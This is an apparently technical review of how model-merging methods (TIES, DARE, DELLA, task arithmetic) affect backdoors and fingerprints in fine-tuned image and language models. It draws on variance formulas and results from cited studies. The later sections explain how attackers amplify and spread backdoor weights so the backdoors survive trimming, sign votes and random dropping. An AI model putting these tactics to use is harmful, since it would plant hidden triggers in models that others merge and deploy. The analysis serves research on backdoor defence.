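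Some programs also offer a choice of voting rule. Hugging Face's *PEFT documentation* lists "total", the magnitude vote, and "frequency", the headcount. The merging tool from PaddlePaddle, a deep-learning platform, has the same options under the names "sum" and "count". Both default to the magnitude vote. A headcount after trimming often ends in a tie, because few models keep an entry at the same weight. MindNLP resolves every tie in favour of plus, so at the fifth weight of the toy merge its headcount would still elect plus and keep the full 0.9. If the signs were reversed, with −0.9 from A and +0.4 from C, the same rule would delete the backdoor.

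In Arcee AI's *mergekit*, the library that Goddard and colleagues describe, users set a multiplier for each model and can choose whether to normalise the multipliers. By default, mergekit normalises them by dividing by their total. Whether this shrinks an unopposed entry depends on which models the total includes. If it includes only the models whose entries survived the vote at that weight, A's 0.9 stays unchanged. If it includes all three models, with equal multipliers, the merged entry is 0.3. With normalisation off, the entry is multiplied by A's multiplier. PaddlePaddle leaves normalisation off by default and gives all models equal multipliers if the user sets none.

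### A mixed result with ten models

Pawlak and colleagues provide the most direct comparison of TIES with task arithmetic for this purpose. They merged one backdoored model with nine clean models for the same task, using a merging coefficient of 0.1 for both methods. On CIFAR100, the attack from *BadMerging* had an ASR of 58% with TIES and 27% with task arithmetic. On ImageNet100, TIES had the lower ASR, at 67% compared with 84% for task arithmetic. The standard deviations were between 8 and 18 percentage points, so the ImageNet100 difference in particular is uncertain.

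The increase on CIFAR100 looks like TIES undoing dilution, but the disjoint mean may not have caused it. Pawlak and colleagues adapted their code from Zhang and colleagues, whose formula uses a sum, and a coefficient of 0.1 makes sense for a sum of ten task vectors. If Pawlak and colleagues also used a sum, TIES scaled each unopposed entry to a tenth of its value, just as task arithmetic did. The vote could still have caused the increase by removing benign entries that oppose the backdoor.

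It could also have come from trimming alone. Trimming discards most of the benign changes, which may leave the merged model closer to the base model, where this attack's trigger already has some effect. Pawlak and colleagues found that in merges of only clean models for one task, such triggers became less effective as they added models. To separate these explanations, one would have to repeat the merge at the same density with and without the vote, and with the mean in place of the sum.

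Neither proposed effect helped the simpler BadNets attack, whose fixed patch is not optimised to fool the base model. Its ASR was below 0.3% with both methods on both datasets.

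## What does random dropping and rescaling do to a backdoor?

DARE drops entries at random, regardless of their size or sign. A backdoor produced by many entries together has almost the same effect afterwards, while the effect of one that relies on only a few depends on which entries happen to be dropped.

### The average stays the same and the noise shrinks with numbers

At a drop rate of p, DARE keeps the expected value of an entry τ but raises its expected square to (1 − p) · τ²/(1 − p)² = τ²/(1 − p). Subtracting the squared mean gives the variance:

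Var(τ′) = τ²/(1 − p) − τ² = τ² · p/(1 − p)

At p = 0.9 the standard deviation of a single entry is three times the entry itself. But a backdoor's effect is a sum over entries. Suppose m entries each raise the score of the attacker's chosen answer by the same amount e, so that the total is me. The draws are independent, so the variances add up to m · e² · p/(1 − p). Taking the square root and dividing by me gives the relative noise:

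relative noise = √( p / ((1 − p) m) )

| Entries sharing the effect (m) | Noise at p = 0.5 | Noise at p = 0.9 | Noise at p = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 300% | 995% |
| 9 | 33% | 100% | 332% |
| 900 | 3.3% | 10% | 33% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.1% | 0.3% | 1% |

The chance that DARE drops all m entries is pᵐ. At p = 0.9, this is 90% for one entry, 35% for ten and 0.003% for a hundred. With ten entries, one remaining entry restores the full original effect, because rescaling multiplies it by ten.

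All of this depends on the rescaling. Without it, random dropping would dilute the expected effect to 1 − p of the original, or a tenth at p = 0.9. Hugging Face's *Model merge* documents a pruning function whose rescaling option is off by default, so someone who calls it directly may get only the diluted effect.

In a merge by task arithmetic, DARE doesn't change the expected result. With λ = 0.3, the fifth weight of the toy merge averages 0.06 with or without DARE, because the opposing entries of B and C also keep their expected values. DARE therefore doesn't change the expected dilution.

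In practice, entries contribute unequally to the backdoor. The formula still holds if we replace m with an effective number of entries, (Σeᵢ)² / Σeᵢ², where eᵢ is the contribution of entry i. If every weight had the same influence and every change helped the backdoor, a vector with d entries and Hoyer sparsity H would have an effective number of about (1 − H)² · d. For the backdoor vectors that Pawlak and colleagues measured, H is near 0.33, so the effective number would be about 45% of all the weights.

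The effective number is probably far lower, because some changes weaken the backdoor. If opposing contributions cancel nine tenths of the total, the noise becomes ten times as large relative to what remains, and the effective number falls by a factor of a hundred.

### Concentration helps against trimming and hurts against dropping

In the trimming example, trimming kept the backdoor in the attacker's model A, which has it all in one weight, and removed it from A′, which spreads it over three. Under DARE, A′ is more likely than A to keep at least part of its backdoor. At a drop rate of 0.5, A loses its backdoor half the time and otherwise has it at double strength. A′ loses its backdoor entirely only one time in eight, and otherwise keeps at least two thirds of the effect.

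*Evil from Within* gives an example from a real network, where one traffic-sign backdoor needed 12 weight changes and another needed more than 1,000. At a 90% drop rate, DARE would remove all 12 changes 28% of the time. If the changes contributed equally, the relative noise would be 87% for the 12-change backdoor and below 10% for one with 1,000 changes. The researchers minimised the number of changes for other reasons and did not test DARE, but a backdoor optimised in this way is about the worst choice for surviving it.

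An attacker can still get a backdoor past both trimming and DARE by spreading it over many moderately large entries. In a model with 8 billion weights, a backdoor of one million equal entries takes up about 0.01% of the weights. To survive trimming at 20% density, each entry has to be larger than about 1.6 times the average absolute change. To survive DARE, the backdoor only needs enough entries, and a million leave 1% noise even at a drop rate of 0.99. The attack in *Merge Hijacking* partly follows this approach by sampling the backdoor vector's entries instead of keeping only the very largest. *RogueMerge* (Zhang, He and colleagues, 2026) goes further and treats the disturbance from merging as bounded noise, which the attacker can train the backdoor to withstand.

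Even a very concentrated backdoor may be worth releasing for an attacker, because each merge makes its own random draw. If a thousand people merge the same model with separate draws at a drop rate of p = 0.9, a single-entry backdoor disappears from about 900 of the results and stays in about 100, at ten times its original size. At that size it may still work, or it may just break the model.

### Where the linear argument stops working

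*A Unified View of Delta Parameter Editing in Post-Trained Large-Scale Models* (2024) extends the argument from individual outputs to the loss, the measure of error that training minimises. To first order, DARE leaves the loss roughly unchanged, because a large model has so many weights that the random gains and losses average out. This result doesn't depend on the dataset, so it should also apply to a dataset of triggered inputs labelled with the attacker's answer. DARE is therefore unlikely to remove a backdoor while keeping the model's skills.

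But a first-order argument can't explain why DARE sometimes fails, as it did on WizardCoder's large changes relative to plain Llama 2. Deng, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *DARE the Extreme*, point out that an unchanged mean is little comfort when the person merging makes only one draw. They derived a bound on how far DARE can move a single output of a layer. For drop rates above 0.5, it is proportional to

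√( p/(1 − p) ) · √( c₁² + c₂² + … + cₙ² )

where cⱼ is the j-th weight change multiplied by its input. The factor p/(1 − p) is the one from the variance above. The second factor is an absolute size, not a relative one. If every weight change is ten times as large, the error is ten times as large too, while the base model that has to absorb it stays the same. Later layers are not linear, and at some point they stop producing anything sensible.

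Deng and colleagues tested this on MetaMath-llema-7B, a mathematics model with an unusually large average weight change of 0.017. The model solved 64.5% of school mathematics problems before any changes were dropped, 51% after DARE dropped 10% of them, and none after it dropped 30%. Magnitude pruning at 30% left the score at 61%. *The Thinking Spectrum* (2025) reports a similar collapse for the weight difference between models that write out their reasoning and models that answer directly. Dropping half of that difference and rescaling the rest destroyed nearly all language ability.

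In such cases DARE removes the backdoor only by ruining the whole model, and the person merging will notice and choose a different drop rate or method. If they switch to magnitude trimming, which copes better with large changes, concentration again helps the attacker.

They could also keep the drop rate and rescale less. Deng and colleagues dropped 99% of the changes in BERT models. On a sentiment task, standard DARE reduced accuracy from 90% to 51%, no better than guessing, and a tuned rescaling factor of about 30, instead of the standard 100, brought it back to 86%. Rescaling less reduces the noise but also cuts the expected size of every change to about 30% of the original, so it would dilute a backdoor equally. The sentiment skill mostly survived that dilution, and a backdoor might too.

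LoRA adapters are a special case because their two thin matrices have far fewer entries than the weight matrix they change. Each entry affects a whole row or column of the resulting update, so the outcome depends on fewer independent random draws. When Deng and colleagues applied DARE to the adapter's own parameters at a drop rate of 0.9, accuracy on the sentiment task fell from 94% to 48%. The same noise affects a backdoor in an adapter if the software drops entries of the thin matrices rather than of their product.

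### How many entries really work together?

The effective number of entries is hard to guess from the size of a model, but it can be measured. Shiromani (2026), in *What a Weight Update Buys*, compared the effect of an update on a language model's output with the average effect of updates that have the same magnitudes but random signs. Call this ratio ρ. It is high when many changes push the output in the same direction. Shiromani derived a formula for the damage that DARE does, as a fraction of the update's own effect:

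relative damage ≈ p / ((1 − p) ρ)

This is the square of the relative noise above, with ρ in place of m. For a single output that responds linearly, ρ equals the effective number of entries, since both are (Σeᵢ)² / Σeᵢ². Shiromani measures effects by KL divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. For small changes, KL divergence grows with the square of the change.

The formula predicted the damage to six released models to within a factor of 2.1, as long as the predicted damage was below about 50%. A reinforcement learning update to OLMo-2-1B had a ρ of 474, and dropping 90% of the update did 2.0% damage, against a predicted 1.9%. For Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, with a ρ of 18, the same drop rate did 53% damage, against a predicted 49%.

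These values of ρ are tiny compared with the number of weights. Supervised fine-tuning stages of Olmo 3, which has 7 billion weights, had values between 3.0 and 3.5. By the formula, dropping 90% of such an update does damage larger than the effect of the whole update. So a backdoor spread over a million weights may have more noise than the 0.3% expected from a million equal contributions.

Shiromani's measurements, however, used ordinary text and no backdoored models. Backdoor training pushes many weights towards one fixed answer on triggered inputs, so the changes to those weights could work together much more closely than changes in an update usually do. Measuring ρ on triggered inputs would show how much random dropping a particular backdoor can survive.

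### Does amplification make a backdoor more fragile?

Even if DARE fails on large weight changes, amplifying a backdoor makes it harder to destroy as long as the changes stay small enough for the linear argument to hold. Multiplying the backdoor vector by c multiplies both its expected effect and its noise by c, so the relative noise stays the same, but the attacker now has more effect than the backdoor needs.

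Suppose a backdoor has 100 equal entries and needs its full original effect to work. At p = 0.9, ten entries survive on average, and the backdoor works only if at least ten do, which happens 55% of the time. If the attacker doubles each entry's size first, five survivors are enough, and the chance rises to 98%. Amplification also makes the backdoor larger relative to the noise DARE adds by dropping the advertised task's entries.

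The drawback is that absolute noise grows with c and also affects clean inputs. How much it grows depends on how the attacker amplifies the backdoor. If one million of 8 billion entries are ten times as large as the typical entry, they add just over 1% to the vector's sum of squares, so the total noise barely changes when all weights matter equally. If the backdoor vector covers the whole network, has the same norm as the clean task vector and is unrelated to it, multiplying the backdoor vector by four raises the sum of squares more than eightfold.

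Large updates can also do worse than the formula predicts. In a reasoning model whose update was 12% of the length of its weight vector, Shiromani found that dropping half of the changes already did 2.1 times the predicted damage. Concentrating amplified entries in a few rows of a matrix is also risky, because the bound by Deng and colleagues applies to each output separately, and the outputs of those rows would take most of the error. So amplification makes a backdoor fragile under DARE only when it makes the total change large, overall or in some part of the network.

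### DELLA drops small entries more often

*DELLA-Merging* (Deep, Bhardwaj and Poria, 2024) combines random dropping with magnitude ranking. DELLA ranks the entries in each row of a weight matrix and assigns each a drop probability pᵢ, from p − ε/2 for the largest to roughly p + ε/2 for the smallest. It rescales each surviving entry by 1/(1 − pᵢ), then holds a sign election and takes the disjoint mean, as TIES does.

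DELLA preserves every entry's expected value, so it doesn't favour large entries on average, but it gives them less noise. With p = 0.7 and ε = 0.4, the largest entry in a row has a drop probability of 0.5 and the smallest about 0.9. A backdoor of 100 equal entries, each the largest in its row, has 10% relative noise, compared with 15% under DARE at the same average drop rate. If the same 100 entries were the smallest in their rows, the noise would be 30%.

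A concentrated backdoor is therefore more likely to survive DELLA than DARE, but its survival is less certain than under trimming. In the same example, DELLA still drops a one-entry backdoor half the time, however large the entry is. Because DELLA ranks entries within each row, an attacker can also place the backdoor in rows that fine-tuning barely changed, where its entries rank higher.

Setting ε to zero gives DARE. Deep and colleagues also describe trimming as a special case, in which the drop probability is 0 for the largest entries and 1 for the rest. Trimming doesn't preserve the expected value, because rescaling can't make up for an entry that is always dropped. It can therefore remove a backdoor's expected effect, whereas any filter that gives every entry some chance of being kept and rescales it accordingly preserves that effect.

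### What happens when TIES follows DARE

Rescaling doesn't change how the surviving entries within a model rank by magnitude, but many of the entries ranked below them are now zeros, so trimming is less likely to remove the surviving ones.

In FusionBench, the combined method has a drop rate and a trim threshold, with example values of 0.5 and 20. If the threshold keeps the largest 20% of all entries, and half of the entries are already zero, then trimming keeps the largest 40% of the survivors. TIES alone would always remove a backdoor entry that ranks in the top 40% of its model but not in the top 20%. With DARE first, the entry survives half the time at double size, so its expected value after trimming equals its original value.

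Applying DARE with drop rate p and then trimming to density k has the same expected effect as trimming alone to density k/(1 − p), until trimming removes only zeros. Under the earlier rough assumptions about trimming, a backdoor that accounts for a tenth of the task vector's sum of squares keeps about 24% of its effect after a trim to 20%. Applying DARE first at a drop rate of 0.5 raises this to about 45% on average. At a drop rate of 0.8 or more, the backdoor keeps its full effect, apart from the noise.

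Skills benefit in the same way. When Yu and colleagues merged an instruction-following model with a coding model, the TIES merge solved none of a set of programming problems, while the merge that applied DARE before TIES solved 18%. Their explanation is that, after DARE, trimming mostly discards values that are already zero. The same explanation should apply to a backdoor.

Some versions skip the trim, including the one in PEFT and the one that the *LFM2 Technical Report* (2025) describes for a family of language models. In these versions, the backdoor entries that remain after random dropping are enlarged by rescaling and only have to match the elected sign to be kept. If all models have the same drop rate, the remaining entries with the opposite sign are enlarged by the same factor, so the relative sizes don't change. But at any given weight, some of those opposing entries have been dropped.

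In the toy merge, whenever A's 0.9 at the fifth weight survives, it outweighs B's −0.3 and C's −0.4 in the sign election, and the disjoint mean keeps it at its enlarged size. When DARE drops it, any surviving values from B and C set the merged entry instead. The merged entry, averaged over all draws with λ = 1, depends on the drop rate as follows.

| Drop rate for all models | Average merged entry |
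|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 |
| 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 0.9 | 0.30 |
| Close to 1 | 0.20 |

At high drop rates, two models rarely both keep their entries for the same weight, so the vote rarely has opposing entries to remove. The merge approaches a plain sum of the task vectors, which is 0.9 − 0.3 − 0.4 = 0.2 here. Dropping therefore weakens the vote's protection against opposing entries, but it doesn't bring back dilution, because the disjoint mean still divides only by the number of surviving entries. Even at a drop rate of 0.9, the average of 0.30 is more than four times the 0.067 that plain averaging gives.

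The outcome is different again when models have different drop rates, which Arcee AI's mergekit allows by letting users set each model's density. With DARE, a low density makes a model's surviving entries larger and more likely to win the vote, though a user who distrusts the model may have chosen that density to reduce its influence. Suppose the attacker's entry were 0.5 instead of 0.9. With no dropping, it would lose to B and C, and the merged entry would be −0.35. At a density of 0.1 for the attacker's model and 1 for the others, it survives one time in ten as 5.0 and wins. The average merged entry is then +0.19, so the low density keeps a backdoor entry that the vote would otherwise have removed.

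## Do ordinary backdoors survive TIES and DARE merges?

Ordinary backdoors often disappear in a merge, but scaling usually removes more of them than trimming, sign election or random dropping does. Some versions of TIES preserve a backdoor that scaling alone would have removed.

### Image classifiers: mostly gone before any filter acts

In 2024, Zhang and colleagues tested four existing attacks on CLIP, a model that classifies an image by matching it to written class names. They merged six models fine-tuned for different image tasks, one of which had a backdoor triggered by a patch covering 1% of the image. Task arithmetic and TIES both used a merging coefficient of 0.3, so their results are comparable. RegMean, a third method, takes a weighted average of the models in each layer, with weights chosen to keep the layer's outputs close to those of the original models. It uses neither trimming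 nor a sign vote. The table gives the ASR when the attacker's task was CIFAR100.

| Attack | Before merging | Task arithmetic | TIES | RegMean |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BadNets | 100% | 5.0% | 2.0% | 1.2% |
| LabelConsistent | 89.5% | 0.7% | 0.5% | 0.5% |
| TrojanNN | 100% | 8.4% | 2.4% | 1.6% |
| Dynamic Backdoor | 100% | 20.9% | 12.9% | 5.4% |

BadNets' attack success rate (ASR) fell by 95 percentage points under task arithmetic, which doesn't filter anything, and by another 3 under TIES. For Dynamic Backdoor, the drops were 79 and 8 points. This comparison somewhat favours scaling because it counts the effect of scaling first, and TIES without any scaling might have removed some of the same points. Filtering made the largest difference when ImageNet100 was the attacker's task, where Dynamic Backdoor's ASR was 25.1% under task arithmetic and 5.5% under TIES. Merges without any backdoored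 model assigned 0.2% to 0.4% of triggered images to the attacker's class, so a few of these backdoors were still weakly active.

Zhang and colleagues plotted the model's internal representations of triggered images at different coefficients to see why scaling is so effective. At a coefficient of 1, the images form a tight cluster that the model assigns to the attacker's class. As the coefficient falls, each image's representation moves steadily back towards its true class. Legitimate skills probably survive the same scaling because they require a smaller change. The base model already classified 59% of clean images correctly across the six tasks, and task arithmetic raised this to about 77%, whereas a backdoor has to move images from the right class into a wrong one.

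The extra reduction under TIES may also come from scaling. These merges used the sum version of TIES, and trimming leaves less to add up, so the total change is smaller than in task arithmetic. Zhang and colleagues observe that their TIES and RegMean merges both stay closer to the base model. Average clean accuracy also fell by about 1.5 points with TIES, which suggests that the filter weakened everything, not the backdoor in particular. RegMean had a lower ASR than TIES for all four attacks on both of the attacker's tasks, and its clean accuracy was higher, at 77.5% against 75.0% with CIFAR100. A merge with no filter can therefore suppress these backdoors at least as well as TIES. None of the merges used DARE.

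### Fingerprints are backdoors that the owner planted

For language models, much of the evidence comes from fingerprints. A model's owner trains it to give a set reply to a secret input, and can later query a suspicious model to check whether it was copied from theirs. A fingerprint is technically a backdoor, and its success rate corresponds to the ASR. But here the model's owner plants the backdoor, and the person merging may be a thief who wants to remove it.

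In *Have You Merged My Model?*, Cong, He and colleagues (2024) used a method called Instructional Fingerprint to make the chat version of Llama 2 memorise secret keys and a fixed reply. They then used mergekit to merge this model with WizardMath-7B, with the two models' shares adding up to 1. *CTCC* (2025) reports similar merges of Llama 2 and WizardMath-7B with more kinds of fingerprint. One is HashChain, which pairs ordinary questions with unrelated answer words. Another, introduced in the paper, is triggered when a user contradicts an earlier message, for example by saying they dislike water and later saying they drank three bottles of it.

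The table shows how often each fingerprint worked when the fingerprinted model made up a large or small share of the merge. In each row, task arithmetic and TIES merged the same two models in the same proportions.

| Fingerprint and how it was planted | Task arithmetic, 80% share | TIES, 80% share | Task arithmetic, 30% share | TIES, 30% share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Instructional Fingerprint, supervised fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 0% | 100% |
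| Instructional Fingerprint, LoRA | 100% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| HashChain, LoRA | 90% | 0% | 10% | 0% |
| Contradiction, LoRA | 100% | 100% | 7% | 99% |
| Contradiction, full fine-tuning | 100% | 100% | 81% | 100% |

Under task arithmetic, most fingerprints faded as their share of the merge fell, just as the image backdoors did. TIES restored some fingerprints that dilution had nearly wiped out, but erased others that dilution had barely weakened.

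Adding DARE to task arithmetic changed little, as expected, because DARE preserves the average of every entry. At a 30% share, the contradiction fingerprint went from 7% to 13% with LoRA and from 81% to 85% with full fine-tuning. Cong and colleagues' tests showed the biggest loss, with Instructional Fingerprint at a 60% share falling from eight successes in eight tests to four. An unlucky random draw is a plausible explanation, since the other shares showed much smaller losses or none.

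### How TIES cancels the dilution

The disjoint mean keeps an unopposed entry at full size, even when the models have unequal shares. *CTCC* describes an average that weights each entry by its model's share but counts only the entries that agree with the elected sign. If the fingerprinted model has share w₁ and its entry x₁ is the only one that survives, the merged entry is w₁x₁/w₁ = x₁. At a 30% share, task arithmetic would shrink it to 0.3x₁.

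Cong and colleagues set TIES to keep 40% of each task vector. If the two models' selections are independent, WizardMath has no entry at 60% of the weights where the fingerprinted model has one. At those weights, the fingerprint's changes survive at full size whether the fingerprinted model's share of the merge is 80% or 10%.

Ordinary skills show the same pattern. In merges without a fingerprint, the chat model's tendency to refuse forbidden questions should nearly disappear when that model has a 10% share. The merged model refused 12% of these questions under task arithmetic, as expected, but 60% under TIES. The chat model on its own refused 78%.

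Results under TIES were almost the same at every ratio, as expected if shares matter so little. The contradiction fingerprint planted with LoRA worked 96% to 100% of the time at model shares from 10% to 90%. *CTCC* also includes ProFlingo, which searches for prompts that provoke odd answers from the original model and plants nothing in the weights. Its success rate therefore gives a rough idea of how much the merged model still resembles the original. Under TIES, ProFlingo scored 64% at all nine ratios, whereas under task arithmetic it ranged from 52% to 100%.

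A test on Qwen2.5-14B, a larger model, shows the trade-off. When the fingerprinted model had a 20% share, the contradiction fingerprint worked 1% of the time under task arithmetic and 70.5% under TIES. At a 70% share, it worked 100% of the time under task arithmetic and 94% under TIES. The cancellation helps a model with a small share and hurts a model with a large one because it also applies to the other model's changes.

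### Why TIES erased HashChain

HashChain most likely disappeared under TIES because TIES adds many of WizardMath's changes at full size. When the model carrying HashChain had a 90% share of the merge, task arithmetic scaled WizardMath's changes down to a tenth, and HashChain still worked 90% of the time. With TIES at the same share, it never worked.

Trimming is another plausible cause, but it can't be the whole explanation. Cong and colleagues note that mergekit skips trimming when it combines DARE with TIES, and in that version HashChain still worked only 10% of the time at a 90% share. Other tests in *CTCC* also point towards interference from new changes, which HashChain seems to tolerate much less well than missing weights. Further training on any of three instruction datasets reduced its success rate to zero in all three model families, while removing 20% of Llama 2 by importance-based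 pruning left it at 70%.

This may be because the HashChain model learned only ten question-answer pairs, each with a different answer word, while the contradiction fingerprint came from 500 example dialogues that all follow one rule and lead to one reply. A single mapping reinforced by many examples can probably tolerate more change to the model before it fails.

TIES preserved Instructional Fingerprint in one set of tests and erased it in the other, but the two versions differed in strength even without a filter. When merged at equal shares using task arithmetic, the version from Cong and colleagues worked in six of eight tests, while the one in *CTCC* worked in none. *CTCC* used LoRA instead of training the whole model, and for the contradiction fingerprint that choice alone made the difference between 7% and 81% at a 30% share. The base models also differed, with a chat model in one case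 and plain Llama 2 in the other.

*MergePrint* (2024) describes a fingerprint designed to survive merging, so it should be harder to remove than an ordinary backdoor. It persisted in merges of up to six models with equal shares, but disappeared under TIES once Swallow-7B was added. Swallow is a Llama 2 model trained extensively on additional Japanese text, so its weight changes are probably unusually large. Large changes would often determine the elected sign and, where no other model's change survived trimming, would enter the merge at full size.

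*SRAF* (2025) offers a different explanation for survival. Its fingerprint, like ProFlingo's, consists of optimised prompts. The paper suggests that optimising these prompts on a pruned model makes them depend on large weights, which survive the filtering in DARE and DELLA. That could help with DELLA, which drops large entries less often, but DARE drops entries regardless of size.

### Are fingerprints tougher than attack backdoors?

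The tests give little reason to think so. Most fingerprints also vanish under task arithmetic with a small share. The image and language-model tests differ mainly in the version of TIES they used. The image tests used the sum, which scales unopposed entries down, and the language-model tests used the average, which doesn't.

A second difference is that an attacker's model also has to learn its advertised task. In *CTCC*, the fine-tuning data consisted only of trigger dialogues and normal conversations that teach the model when to withhold the fingerprint response, so the fingerprint accounted for much of the task vector and had little competition for places among the largest entries. A lightly planted backdoor in an attacker's model may rank lower. A fingerprint doesn't need this advantage to survive, however, since the Instructional Fingerprint that Cong and colleagues tested survived TIES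 inside a full chat model. It is unsafe to assume that an ordinary attack backdoor in a language model would fare worse in the same software.

### A case where trimming probably did the work

Cong and colleagues also tested a watermark that is, in effect, triggered by the precision at which the model runs. Many people run language models with weights rounded to 8-bit integers to save memory. The watermark's training changes each weight only within the range that rounds to the same integer, so the rounded model behaves normally. At full precision, the model answers every question with a message that the watermark is active.

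These changes have to be small, so trimming is likely to remove them. At a 90% share, the watermark appeared in 92% of tests under task arithmetic and in 22.5% under TIES. It appeared in 89% with DARE before TIES, where mergekit skips trimming but still elects signs. This makes trimming the most likely cause of the drop under TIES.

The contrast was even greater at equal shares: 0% under task arithmetic, 7% under TIES and 98.5% with DARE before TIES. The last of these merged models was useless even in 8-bit form, solving only 6% of the mathematics problems. Cong and colleagues blame DARE's rescaling, which enlarges the surviving changes until they no longer fit within the rounding range. But DARE with task arithmetic also rescales, and it left no watermark at equal shares, so TIES's averaging step probably contributed too, by cancelling the dilution.

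An ordinary backdoor has no such limit on the size of its changes, so this result is better evidence of what trimming can do than of what it will usually do.

### Merging to clean a backdoored model

Some researchers merge models to remove backdoors. In *Here's a Free Lunch*, Arora, He and colleagues (2024) trained five BERT classifiers, each with a different kind of backdoor. The triggers ranged from rare words to an unusual sentence structure. They merged all five with one clean model trained on the same data. Only one of the six models had any given backdoor, so a plain average diluted it to a sixth.

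On film reviews, the average ASR fell from 95.0% to 23.1% with plain averaging and to 22.8% with TIES. A clean model also gave the attacker's answer to 18.4% of the triggered reviews, so most of what remained wasn't due to the backdoor. The clean model's rate was this high partly because some triggers rewrite the text, which can make a review harder to classify. Averaging ended 4.7 points above the clean model's rate and TIES 4.4 points above it. On three other datasets, the two methods differed by at most 3.3 points, and TIES did better on two and worse on one. Both methods merged the same models in each comparison, although TIES may have scaled the result differently.

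TIES did worse than plain averaging when the clean models were trained on other collections of reviews. This fits the arithmetic above, because models trained on different data are likely to agree on fewer large changes, and unopposed entries are not diluted. Plain averaging with a single clean model trained on IMDB reviews still left the rare-word backdoor working 99.5% of the time, and it took three clean models from different collections to bring that down to 13%. Training time also mattered. When Arora and colleagues trained a backdoored model for nine passes through the data and its clean partner for three, the average of the two had an ASR of 67%.

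*Lethe* (Chen, Sun and colleagues, 2025) adapts the idea for a customer who has paid an untrusted company to fine-tune a language model. The customer trains a clean model with LoRA on about a tenth of the data and merges it with the company's model. The full method also adds dictionary definitions of keywords to each prompt, but merging accounts for nearly all of the drop in attack success. For Llama 2 on film reviews, five backdoors had attack success rates between 74% and 100%. Merging alone lowered these to between 3% and 9%, while the definitions alone left them between 71% and 96%. The default merge interpolates between the two models, with no filter.

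Chen and colleagues compared merging methods on nine combinations of dataset and attack. TIES brought the attack success rate (ASR) below 10% in seven of them. One exception was a backdoor made by directly editing a few weights of an emotion classifier. TIES left an ASR of 22.5% in that case and cut clean accuracy from 73.5% to 52.6%, whereas linear interpolation raised accuracy to 88.7%. Chen and colleagues suspect that trimming removed useful knowledge. TIES was about as accurate as the alternatives in most of the other combinations, so its poor showing in this comparison is largely due to this one result.

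The other exception was a chat backdoor that spreads its trigger over several turns. Its ASR was 38% before merging, 36.5% after TIES and 10.5% after linear interpolation. All methods ran with mergekit's default settings, which don't guarantee equal scaling, so the gap between TIES and linear interpolation can't be attributed to trimming or the sign vote. TIES's disjoint mean could explain it, since linear interpolation dilutes even unopposed changes.

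## How do attackers concentrate a backdoor in weights that the filters keep?

Ordinary backdoors fade in a merge mainly because scaling weakens them, and trimming can then remove part of what is left. Attackers can counter both by changing the backdoor vector before they release the model. LoBAM multiplies the vector by a constant. Merge Hijacking drops the vector's small entries more often than its large ones and enlarges those that remain. Sparse Backdoor Vectors keeps an entry only if its sign is the same in several comparisons between a backdoored model and clean ones. The last two attacks also amplify the backdoor, so it is hard to tell how much of their success comes from choosing the right weights.

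### Amplifying only the backdoor

*LoBAM* (Yin, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) considers an attacker who has only enough resources for LoRA fine-tuning. With full fine-tuning, the attack from *BadMerging* had an ASR of about 98% after merging. With LoRA, the ASR fell to between 47% and 59% on the attacker's own dataset, and to between 30% and 42% when the triggered images came from another model's dataset. This is probably because LoRA changes the weights so little. On the attacker's own dataset, the fully fine-tuned model was at a Euclidean distance of 129 from the base model, while the LoRA versions were between 4 and 8 away.

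To make up for this, the attacker fine-tunes two LoRA models for the same task, one backdoored and one clean, and multiplies the difference by a factor c:

θ(released) = θ(clean) + c · (θ(backdoored) − θ(clean)) = θ(clean) + cβ

Under task arithmetic, a backdoor amplified by a factor of c enters the merge at λc times its original size, while the advertised skill is scaled by λ as usual. With λ = 0.2, for example, c = 5 would cancel the dilution.

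Amplifying the backdoor should also help it survive trimming. Under the same rough assumptions as before, a backdoor that accounts for a tenth of the task vector's sum of squares keeps about 24% of its effect at 20% density. If the attacker triples the backdoor vector, its share of the sum of squares rises to half. Trimming then keeps about 42% of an effect three times as large, which is 1.27 times the original effect and more than five times what survives without amplification.

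Larger entries also win more sign votes. In the earlier example of five benign models with independent entries of +1 or −1, tripling an attacker's entry from 1.5 to 4.5 raises its chance of winning from 81% to 97%. Under DARE, amplification means the backdoor can lose some of its effect and still work, as in the earlier example.

Yin and colleagues tested LoBAM on a large CLIP image model, merging one malicious model with five benign ones. When the attacker trained on CIFAR100, the attack success rate was above 98% on both CIFAR100 and another model's dataset, while the best competing attack reached at most 57%. *From Parameters to Feature Space* (2026), which proposes a defence, uses LoBAM to represent attackers with limited resources.

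Yin and colleagues base their explanation on an earlier finding that malicious training mainly changes certain layers and leaves others to the normal task. Amplification doesn't require this separation, because subtracting the clean model removes whatever the two models share in every layer. The difference still contains ordinary variation between training runs, which the attacker also amplifies.

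LoBAM also reports that multiplying the whole backdoored model by a constant works badly. But that multiplies the base model's weights too, which would disturb any network. A fairer comparison would scale only the attacker's whole task vector. This would counter dilution as effectively as LoBAM's method does, but it wouldn't help against trimming.

### Dropping small entries more often

Yuan, Shi and colleagues (2025) designed *Merge Hijacking* for language models. The attacker computes a backdoor vector from a mixture of datasets, so that the trigger works on many tasks. The attacker then ranks the vector's entries by magnitude, drops entries at random so that larger ones are more likely to stay, and divides each remaining entry by its probability of staying. The attacker amplifies the resulting vector, adds it to the base model, and fine-tunes the modified model on data for the advertised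 task that includes some poisoned examples.

The random dropping is nearly the same as DELLA's, except that it ranks all entries of the backdoor vector together instead of row by row. The backdoor should survive DARE and DELLA as long as its effect is spread across enough entries.

This dropping concentrates the backdoor only slightly. At the default settings, even the smallest entries have a 50% chance of staying. For a vector of Laplace-distributed entries, the Hoyer sparsity would rise only from 0.29 to about 0.35. Rescaling also enlarges small surviving entries more than large ones, which narrows the gap between them. The attack therefore has to rely mostly on amplification to get past trimming.

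Yuan and colleagues merged three Llama-3-8B models fine-tuned for short classification tasks. The attacker's model judged whether two sentences had the same meaning. The other two judged whether a text answered a question and whether a message was hateful. The trigger was a rare word, and the target output was a fixed word. The attack success rate (ASR) on the three tasks was 100% under task arithmetic, about 94% under DARE and 95% to 97% under DELLA. BadNets had an ASR of 0% under all three merging methods. Results for Mistral-7B and Qwen-7B were similar.

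The DARE test was mild, with a drop rate of only 0.2. A drop rate of 0.9 would produce six times as much relative noise, by the earlier noise formula. The main tables don't include TIES, so they don't show how the attack fares against trimming combined with a sign vote. The closest substitute is Model Breadcrumbs, which discards both the smallest entries and the largest outliers. The attack's ASR against it was about 92%.

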